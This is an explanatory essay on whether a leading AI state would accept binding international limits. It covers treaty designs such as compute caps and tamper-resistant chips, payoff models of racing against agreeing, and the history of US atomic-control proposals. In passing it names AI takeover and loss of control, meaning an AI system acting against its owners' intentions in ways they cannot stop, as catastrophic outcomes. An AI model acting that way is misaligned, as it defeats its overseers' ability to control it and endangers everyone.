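# Whether a state with a decisive lead in AI would accept binding limits on itself

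## What would it mean for a leading state to bind itself?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit what states may build or do with it, for example by capping the size of the systems a country may train or restricting which weapons its armed forces may let software control. Any such agreement depends above all on the leading state, or leader, meaning the state whose AI capabilities, including those of its companies, are ahead of every other state's. In 2026 the leader is the United States, and the follower, the state next behind it, is China. The leader has the most to give up. If its government expects the lead to become lasting dominance, it may see little reason to accept the rules it would like everyone else to keep.

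Suppose a government believes its AI will soon outmatch every rival's, and it is considering an agreement like the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training any AI system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used in training). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly four times the upper threshold, so developers would have to give up training at a scale they have already reached.

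Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) opens by quoting President Donald Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence."

### Decisive advantage and ordinary leads

The draft is so hard to sign because of the belief in a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, as Katja Grace (2014) summarised it in *Superintelligence 7*. He was asking about a single AI project, possibly quite a small one, rather than a state. Such a project might go on to establish a singleton,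 which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

Writers on security now apply the idea of a decisive advantage mostly to states, and they differ over how much power it requires. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a state that can secure the outcomes it wants through every kind of power and can hold that position indefinitely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines the advantage as enough military superiority to take over the world in effect. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Delaney writes that a state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly succeed against a rival but might still lose trade, or even cities, in the attempt. Only an "overwhelming" advantage would let it win with almost no losses.

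Nuclear weapons are the main reason the bar for a decisive advantage is so high. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which new cyberweapons or drones let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance. Only the monopoly is clearly a decisive advantage, because a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse some of its demands.

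Most technological leads are not decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed that the prevailing aim in American politics was a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. They argue that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden increase in military capability, because rivals can keep pace with a gradual improvement or interfere before it is complete. The new systems would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Delaney likewise thinks that a decisive lead depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, and that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

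A state's lead also depends on who controls the AI systems. Grace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many different parties controlled the copies. American companies sell their models widely, so some of what they build gives the American state no advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that a lead of six months could become decisive. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, each advance speeds up the next, so any gap between first and second place widens at a growing rate, and the leader can use its lead to build weapons that neutralise its opponents' defences. The two rival doctrines in the survey each reject a premise of this argument. One holds that nobody will keep control of such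 systems, the other that AI will replace a great deal of human labour without overturning the military balance.

Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. In a contribution to Grace's post, Paul Christiano doubted it for small groups, arguing that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. His objection is weaker for a superpower, which starts from a much larger base. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders, the people who would have to decide, and found deep technical uncertainty. A government that turns down the draft treaty would be acting on a guess about the future, which can shape its decision even if it is wrong.

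### From a statement to a lock

A binding limit is a legal duty that a state owes to other states not to do something it could otherwise do. Governments can offer many things that resemble one, and it is useful to rank them by what would stop a leading state that changed its mind.

Very little stands in the way of a leader that has only made a statement. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, because they cost nothing to give; a public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty at least stakes a reputation. A nonbinding declaration is a public statement of intent between states that creates no legal duty. Other governments can reproach a signatory for ignoring it, but the signatory has broken no law. (The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and neither has accepted a binding limit.)

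Domestic law is a weaker way for a state to bind itself than its legal force can make it seem. Congress could pass a statute requiring its consent before the president launched a first strike with AI-derived weapons. An official who ignored the statute would break American law, but China would have no claim under it, and Congress could repeal it at any time.

A treaty creates a duty to other states. Arms treaties commonly include an exit clause that lets a party withdraw after giving notice, so the leader is bound only until it chooses to leave and the notice period ends. A few months' warning is useful in most fields, but it would be less useful to a follower that had stopped building AI while the leader kept a head start.

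Verification, or checking that states keep an agreement, can make it hard for a leading state to break a treaty unnoticed, though the state could still break it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and interviews and whistleblowers would help expose forbidden research.

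The strongest form of binding is a physical restriction that the state cannot lift alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that blocks any computation violating an agreed set of rules. The chips would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed the update. This would make a legal duty to follow the rules hard to break. A state able to manufacture its own chips could still leave gradually by making new ones without the processor, but the other parties would have time to react.

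If one state found a flaw in the lock that freed its chips, it could end up as the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think even that possibility might deter major powers. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate by the lock's developers that the technology might take several years to develop.

### Rules for whom

Some limits restrict the leader as much as everyone else, such as the FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Others exempt the leader, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire any. An AI treaty of this kind might cap training everywhere except in the leader's government laboratories.

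Some proposals restrict only states other than the leader. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggested that the United States offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. The adversaries would get a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and the world would get a nonproliferation regime. The United States would make promises, but none of them would limit the AI it may build. All of these arrangements are called international rules for AI, so a leader's enthusiasm for "rules" means little unless we know which states they would cover.

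Formally equal limits can also affect states unequally. A ceiling is a greater sacrifice for a state that could otherwise have exceeded it. And states under the same restrictions may not have an equal say over them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and other countries join a regime that those two run.

The content of the rule also matters. Aarne and Petrie contrast balance-of-power guarantees, under which a state forgoes a technological advantage or shares it, with sovereignty guarantees, under which it keeps developing AI but gives credible assurance that it will not threaten other states' security. It might, for instance, promise not to build systems that defeat their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to strongly prefer sovereignty guarantees. Such a promise could apply equally to every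 state and still leave the leader's advantage almost intact.

### Entering and staying

Joining an agreement and remaining in it are separate decisions, and a state can have good reason for one without the other. Aarne and Petrie give the problem a simple mathematical form. They set the value of a world in which both sides keep the agreement at 1. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Let W be the value of winning the race, and let D be the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control (an AI system acting against its owners' intentions in ways they cannot stop). P is the chance that the first side to break the agreement goes on to win. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as

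W × (1 − D) × P < 1

In the example, W = 1.5 and D = 0.1, so the agreement is stable as long as P is below 0.74. If verification exposes a breach quickly, the other side resumes the race at once and P remains close to one half, so both sides stay in the agreement.

The same inequality determines whether the leader joins an agreement, but its P is already high because it starts ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might still find it worthwhile to join, given plausible values. With their own example values, however, the leader stays out, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, slightly above 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above one in six, or if the follower offered concessions that made the agreement worth about 8% more to it.

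The result depends most on W. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have, whose W is near 1, and states that value additional territory and resources in proportion to their size, whose W would be between 2 and 10. A government that takes decisive advantage seriously and wants it probably has a W above 1.5. At W = 3, with the same 80% chance of winning, it would join only if it thought catastrophe more likely than not.

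The model also treats the two sides as equals once they join the agreement, which need not be true. A leader that keeps all its chips and researchers keeps much of its head start, so it remains tempted to leave. Aarne and Petrie warn that under an agreement that relies on inspection alone, those chips could return to forbidden work on the day the agreement collapsed. Chips that enforce the rules themselves would prevent that, unless someone had found a way around their restrictions.

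### Who "the state" is

So far we have treated the leader as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences, but no actual state is like that. Delaney makes the same simplification and finds it somewhat accurate for China, but notes that in the United States independent private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. A treaty would bind the American government, which would then have to bind the companies.

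Foreign observers may not see much distance between a state and its AI companies. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had surpassed human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. The Defense Department has since awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

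The president and Congress have long disagreed about who may limit the use of force. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal declaration of war, but Patell and Guest recount that presidents have ordered limited strikes without that approval. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. During the 2011 air strikes in Libya, the executive branch argued that the operation did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. Bills to revise these rules were introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. A restriction on AI-enabled first strikes would become part of this dispute.

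Limits on the armed forces would also be hard to enforce, because the armed forces would probably develop the most worrying AI-derived weapons in secret. The Defense Department keeps its most sensitive technologies in Special Access Programs, and for some of these the secretary of defense may brief only a handful of senior members of the relevant congressional committees and their staff. Most legislators would not know about a weapon in such a program, so they could not enforce a limit on it.

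Stronger commitments also need more people to agree. A president can make a statement or join a nonbinding declaration alone. A signed treaty binds a state only after ratification, a domestic step that in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

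## Why might a state expecting decisive advantage refuse equal rules?

A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI can justify refusing equal rules, meaning rules that restrict the leader as much as everyone else, with an argument in four premises:

1. Its lead in AI will give it a decisive advantage.
2. Its decision-makers believe this.
3. Equal rules would cost it more than they would give it.
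4. No danger that it shares with its rivals is large enough to outweigh that cost.

To refuse equal rules, a state needs only to believe that its lead will be decisive, since governments act on what they expect. Whether the lead would really be decisive determines whether refusing is a mistake, and evidence on the question could change the belief. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly breaks down the case for an American race, starting with the claim that some AI technology could give a superpower a decisive advantage. A government that refuses must also expect its own lead to produce that advantage before its rivals catch up.

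Many opponents of limits don't claim that an AI lead would be decisive. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, call the United States the clear leader in AI but add that its dominance is "not a given". They think other nations would use any new limits on American industry to catch up or even race ahead, and that it would be foolish for the country to restrict itself. This reasoning also applies to an ordinary lead, so showing that no AI lead can be decisive would weaken the case for refusal but not eliminate it.

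### Could an AI lead be decisive?

The case for a decisive lead has to explain how AI would remove a rival's ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Some simple algebra in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on this. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can be used, I the cost of striking, and R the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Striking pays only if the prize, V, is large enough:

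V > (I + (1 − π) × R) / π

If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize has to be worth more than all the damage from retaliation. At a 95% chance, leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, the prize needs to be worth only about one-nineteenth of that damage. The same model treats the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) as facing no retaliation, provided the AI serves that state. Holding back would then not make catastrophe less likely. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that retaliation is impossible, which the algebra does not support.

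The best reason to believe that a lead in AI could be decisive is that AI might expose submarines, which are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are, and suggests that AI might also locate mobile missile launchers on land. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it otherwise would have in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years past the level once expected at the end of the class's service.

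Defenders would struggle to adapt at that speed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. It also questions whether any credible modification could protect existing systems against weaknesses that AI finds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, went further, writing that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

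The case against starts from how certain an attacker would need to be. Two guests on a podcast that Luisa Rodriguez summarised pointed out that nobody can test a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target. AI-targeted strikes could not reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. The guests thought cyberattacks on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons were more plausible, but they did not think a 95% effective first strike would change the stakes. If that figure means the share of warheads destroyed, an enemy with 400 would have 20 left. If it means the chance of complete success, the algebra above suggests that a government willing to gamble on average outcomes might still attack. The guests' conclusion depends on governments refusing to gamble with their own cities, which seems a reasonable guess about most of them.

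Superior planning and speed might also give a smaller advantage than people expect. An AGI that could simulate a battle in great detail might find the way through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that those losses would still be substantial. Armed forces also have to absorb what the laboratories produce. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and that an organisation that cannot absorb AI cannot benefit from it, however much is available.

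The submarine example has the same weakness. Making research ten times faster would not build the new sensors or spread them across an ocean, and slow procurement would delay the attacker as well as the defender. Cyberattacks avoid that delay because software does not have to be manufactured, but they are also the least safe kind of attack to rely on untested. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study by Coates that finds a decisive advantage unlikely for technical reasons of this kind. Such an advantage remains possible, especially if AI speeds up manufacturing as much as research, but a leader would find it hard to know that it had one before trying to use it.

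### What the leader gives up by joining

If the leader accepts that its advantage is only probable, an inequality by Aarne and Petrie gives the condition under which it would refuse an equal agreement. The agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are each worth 0. The leader refuses when W × (1 − D) × P is above 1, where W is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and P is the leader's chance of winning.

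With W at 1.5, D at 0.1 and P at 0.8, the leader only just refuses. The inequality can also show how dangerous the race must look before the leader joins. If A is what the agreement is worth to the leader, it joins when

D > 1 − A / (W × P)

A equals 1 in an equal agreement, and concessions from the follower would raise it. The table shows how high the chance of catastrophe must be before the leader joins, for several values of W and P.

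| Value of winning (W) | 80% chance of winning, equal agreement | 80% chance, agreement worth 1.2 | 95% chance of winning, equal agreement | 95% chance, agreement worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | any risk | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 38% | 25% | 47% | 37% |
| 3 | 58% | 50% | 65% | 58% |

How much the leader values dominance (W) affects the risk it will tolerate more here than its confidence of winning does. At W = 1.5, raising its chance of winning from 80% to 95% adds 13 percentage points to that risk. Doubling W to 3 while its chance stays at 80% adds about 42 points.

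No one can measure W directly. For a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, W is about one divided by the share the state would hold under the agreement. A state that expects half of everything has a W of 2, and one that expects a tenth has a W of 10. With a W of 10 and a 95% chance of winning, the leader would refuse the agreement until it thought catastrophe was about 89% likely. A state with a W close to 1 would join even if it saw no danger of catastrophe, because winning would gain it little and it could still lose.

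In the table, concessions that raise A, the value of the agreement, from 1 to 1.2 roughly halve the risk at which a leader with a 95% chance of winning and W at 1.5 will join. But a concession is worth less to a government that expects to be able to demand it later. If the follower offers trade access or territory that the leader thinks it could soon take for nothing, A may hardly rise. Expecting a decisive advantage therefore makes the leader harder to persuade with concessions, as well as more confident of winning.

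### Defeat, catastrophe and a slower race

Aarne and Petrie admit that their model is simple, and two of the weaknesses they name bear directly on whether a leader refuses.

These payoffs count defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war or an AI takeover, although most states would rather be conquered than destroyed. If defeat is worth 0.3 and catastrophe 0, racing becomes slightly more attractive. With winning worth 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join an agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 21%, up from 17%. For a leader with a 95% chance of winning, the threshold rises by less than one point, because that leader is unlikely to lose. The change matters more in a close race. If the two sides have even chances and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the value of racing rises from 0.68 to 0.81, so an agreement between equals becomes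 somewhat less secure.

The opposite adjustment is just as consistent with preferring defeat to catastrophe. If defeat stays at 0 and catastrophe scores −1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as the agreement is above it. A leader with an 80% chance of winning then joins if it thinks catastrophe is more than 9% likely, and one with a 95% chance joins if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 18% likely. At the illustrative D of 0.1, the first leader would now sign instead of refusing. The two versions differ in how much worse catastrophe is than the agreement, relative to how much better victory is than the agreement. A government that thinks racing could end in human extinction, and not just in a very bad war, has reason to prefer this one.

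The other weakness is that D stays fixed however far ahead the leader is. With W at 1.5, every state in the model joins once D exceeds one in three, even a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state with an enormous lead could give up part of it to make its work safer. A leader that has a 95% chance of winning and puts D at 0.35 gets a product of 0.93, so it joins. If it could slow down and cut D to 0.15 while keeping an 85% chance of winning, the product would be 1.08 and it would refuse. A large lead therefore lets the leader proceed carefully by itself instead of racing at full speed or signing.

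Whether a leader can avoid catastrophe by developing AI carefully depends partly on the follower, which may keep racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leader that pauses for a year to do safety research while a follower six months behind races on. The inputs are illustrative and include a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed. If the follower stops being a danger once the leader finishes first, the pause cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%. Careful progress alone is therefore a good substitute for an agreement only if the leader can make the follower stop, which is close to what a decisive advantage means. A leader with a smaller advantage would also have to rely on its rival being careful.

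### Freezing the lead or erasing it

Aarne and Petrie also assume that a leader that signs on to equal rules gives up its chance of winning. If the rules let the leader keep its lead, the claim that it loses more than it gains from them looks much weaker.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses develops AI with the greatest possible care, which slows it down, but if both pause, their relative chances stay the same and the leader keeps its advantage. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 95% of the time if both states behaved alike. By the paper's formulas, at the lower of its two plotted levels of technical uncertainty, racing against a paused rival raises the leader's chance of winning to about 99%.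 That gain is small next to a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the leader pauses even if it considers catastrophe no worse than defeat. When the two states are level, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance from 50% to about 82%, and neither pauses unless it considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

A leader that is far ahead is the hardest to persuade in Aarne and Petrie's model and the easiest in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In the second model, the follower is the one that resists. With only a 5% chance of winning, it keeps racing until it thinks catastrophe is about 3.9 times as bad as victory is good. The models disagree almost entirely because they differ in how the agreement affects the lead. A leader can accept a rule that makes everyone slower and safer and still expect to win, but it has much more reason to refuse a rule under which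 nobody can expect to win.

Gan makes a similar assumption. In his example, survival is worth 1 to a country, full control of the future is worth another 4, and a mutual pause preserves the share of control that each side would win in a race. If each would win half, each gains 1.5 from pausing, before monitoring costs. If the leader would win 60%, its gain rises to 1.62 and the follower's falls to 1.38, because the leader has more to lose in a catastrophe. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the time a follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. The leader therefore has less warning time, even though its visible lead in capability has not changed.

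The rules negotiators might write fall between these extremes. Aarne and Petrie note that a cap on the computing power used in training would still let a country with more chips overall run more AI research assistants and improve its methods faster. A cap on the total size of data centres would also remove that advantage. Compulsory sharing of the best models, or a single international project for all frontier development, would leave little of the lead. A state that is behind will prefer the stricter rules, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to press for them early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

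Whatever the rule, inspection would also require the leader to reveal the most, because it has the best methods. McBride and Thierer argue that monitoring AI would require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which competing countries are unlikely to grant. Aarne and Petrie hope that tamper-resistant chips could let a state prove that it is complying without opening its laboratories, but the technology does not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

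Whether a leader loses more than it gains from equal rules depends on the rule. A leader that sees real danger in racing gives up little by accepting a freeze that preserves the current ranking, but a rule that equalises capabilities takes away nearly everything it hoped to win. The more permanent the freeze, the closer the leader's loss comes to its loss under an equalising rule, because its lead can't become decisive if it can never grow.

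### Superiority and restraint

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the competition for power, expect leading states to refuse even favourable bargains. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions and are safest when they dominate, so they rarely stop seeking more power. On this view, W is high for every great power, and A is lower because a government would count its rival's gains from an agreement as its own losses.

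Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a blunt realist case against AI treaties in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between adversaries of this kind is politically impossible, and predict that states will undermine any framework that "actually restricts their ability to improve their relative standing". They also argue that formally equal rules would be unequal in practice, because American courts would enforce a treaty and the Chinese Communist Party would ignore it. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

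Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States deny China chips, software and talent without accepting any limit itself. In the model, that raises the leader's chance of winning and leaves it free to race. They cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies will last five to ten years. They say Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this figure. The same part describes serious gaps in the existing controls and reports that at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought restricted American chips through cloud services. A policy of denial might also raise D, if China came to see the choice as fighting early or losing for good.

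The historical examples support a narrower claim than the one about superiority. Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms treaties show that weaker or rival states cheat, but not that leading states never sign. The United States did sign arms treaties with the Soviet Union, though these examples do not settle whether it would have done so with a decisive advantage.

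Liberal theorists of international relations reply that restraint can serve the strong. Patell and Guest apply this idea to AI, exploring how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They consider this strategy plausible enough to weigh against the alternatives, and stress that its purpose would be to benefit Americans by making a frightened rival less likely to launch a preventive attack. They point out that the United States at times built its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. But the restraint they describe limits only how the United States uses AI and leaves it free to build the most powerful AI it can, so a leader could accept all of it and still refuse equal rules.

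G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars, gives the fullest version of the liberal argument. Ikenberry, a political scientist, argued that a state that emerges from a war far stronger than the rest can dominate the others, abandon them, or use its power to build a lasting order. To build one, it ties itself to institutions, such as alliances and joint decision-making bodies, that limit how arbitrarily it can use its strength. In return, weaker states, which now have less reason to fear being dominated or deserted, agree to join and stop resisting.

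The strong state spends less on forcing others to comply, and it sets rules while it is at its strongest that continue to favour it after its power declines. Ikenberry called this strategic restraint. He thought democracies were better placed to offer it because other governments can watch their decisions being made and try to influence them. In the model, such a bargain raises A, the value of an agreement to the leader. If winning is worth 1.5 and other states' willing cooperation raises A to 1.2, a leader with a 95% chance of winning will join if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 16% or more, rather than 30%.

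Both of Ikenberry's reasons weaken as the expected advantage grows. A leader needs other states' consent only if forcing them would be hard, and it needs to fix the rules early only if it expects to decline. A decisive advantage would remove both needs because, by definition, its holder can go on using it. His theory is therefore the clearest guide for a leader that doubts its lead will be decisive and knows its bargaining position may never improve. Even then, the institutions he studied fell short of equal rules. The International Monetary Fund, founded at the end of the Second World War, weighted votes largely by each member's financial contribution, which gave the United States by far the largest share.

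## What did the United States offer while it alone had the atomic bomb?

The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, on conditions that the Soviet Union would not accept. It had tested the first bomb in July 1945 and kept its monopoly until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Winston Churchill thought the bomb could keep the Soviet Union in check and let the United States and Britain run world affairs for some time, though American army planners expected it to do little more than slow a Soviet advance. The offer is evidence that expecting dominance does not always lead a state to refuse equal rules.

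The American offer went through several versions of "international control", under which states would hand the regulation of atomic weapons, and of the science and materials behind them, to multilateral agreements or an international organisation (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Broadly, as the proposals grew more detailed, the United States promised to give up more eventually, and the Soviet Union would have had to do more first. Only two of the American versions reached Soviet diplomats as formal proposals.

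### Telling the Soviet Union early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to give up its secrecy before it had a working bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. In a memorandum for Roosevelt he warned of an arms race and asked for a complete exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. He did not say how anyone would check compliance, what would become of the plants and weapons, or in what order states would act. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, who mostly came away suspecting that he might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

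In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, made a more cautious proposal to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The United States would share scientific information with every country but keep manufacturing and military details secret, and an international organisation would carry out inspections. Stimson at that point wanted something in return for any sharing. As late as July 1945, he thought the United States should insist on a freer Soviet society before cooperating on the bomb.

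By September Stimson had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he warned that the Soviets would resent such a demand and that it would make an agreement less likely. He proposed that the United States, after talking to the British, offer the Russians a bargain directly. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the British and Russians did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent. They might also share the commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

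Under this plan, the United States would have made a large and immediate concession by giving Moscow a say over the use of the only atomic bombs in existence. But the plan would have largely preserved the American lead, because the impounded bombs would have stayed in the United States and the Soviet Union would have had none. Stimson never explained why Stalin should accept that, or how the Americans would know that Soviet work had stopped. He proposed neither inspectors nor penalties, and he admitted that the United States might be "gambling on their good faith". If the Soviets broke the agreement, he reasoned, they would start producing bombs a little sooner than they otherwise would have. He thought it more dangerous to go on negotiating about other things with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would make the Soviets more suspicious and spur them to build their own.

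Stimson presented the idea to the cabinet on 21 September 1945, his last day in office. According to *Search for a Policy on International Control*, a Department of Energy history of these months, when the cabinet discussed sharing information about the bomb, James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, objected that it was "the property of the American people". Some of those present thought Stimson wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and successor, wrote that he was in "thorough agreement" with Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Truman had told Stimson much the same in private. But in October he told Congress that he would begin talks with Britain and Canada first, and five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details. No American diplomat proposed Stimson's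 bargain to Moscow.

### What Byrnes learned in London

Stimson's main opponent was James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who expected the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was going to the September conference of foreign ministers in London with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference ended with little progress.

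Byrnes came to support international control gradually. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on 10 October he said he felt closest to the views of General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and thought it too early to discuss international cooperation. He planned to urge Truman to delay. But the British and Canadian leaders were due in Washington in November, and a week before they arrived he asked Bush for a policy paper. By December he had adopted a modified form of Bush's plan.

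Zaidi and Dafoe say Byrnes changed his mind because he discovered that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The Department of Energy adds that working through the United Nations (UN) let him put off direct talks with the Soviets on substance, which makes his change of mind look less complete. The two explanations are compatible. In the terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, Byrnes had learned that W was lower than he had assumed, at least in negotiations. That gave him a reason to consider limits, but not to give anything up quickly.

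Bush's plan suited that mood because the parties would give things up in stages. In the first stage, every country would open its research laboratories to foreign scientists through a UN agency. In the second, states would gradually exchange information about raw materials, plants and industrial uses while the UN built up an inspection system. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage, when all countries would restrict themselves to such uses.

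Byrnes immediately asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively proposed that it keep making the explosive material but announce, at a suitable moment in the talks, that it would not assemble the material into bombs. It would store the material as metal bars for future power stations and invite inspectors to see them once a system of inspection existed. They noted that the only disadvantage to the United States would be a "period of preparation" before it could use the material in weapons. This would have been a small concession and easy to reverse, since the stock would have kept growing, but the government went on making bombs anyway.

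Truman and the two visiting prime ministers accepted the substance of Bush's plan on 15 November and called for a UN commission to work out proposals in separate, successive stages. For the Moscow conference in December, a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned the plan into an American negotiating text, but let states begin a new stage before they had finished the last. A dispute over the first stage would then have been less of an obstacle to everything that followed, including American disarmament. Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of the version he presented in Moscow, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

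The Soviets surprised Byrnes by agreeing to nearly everything. The Americans wanted a commission set up by the UN General Assembly and "responsible to" it, Addison reported from London in *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (1945). The Soviets insisted that it answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members leaned towards the United States, whereas each of the five great powers had a veto in the Council. The Assembly created the commission on these terms on 24 January 1946. Its mandate, reproduced in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), again put the stages in strict order, with "the successful completion of each" building confidence before the next began.

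### Owning the dangerous plants

In January 1946 Byrnes asked his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on what the United States should propose to the new commission. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the others how atomic energy worked and did much of the drafting. In March Acheson sent Byrnes their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants offered it only as "a place to begin".

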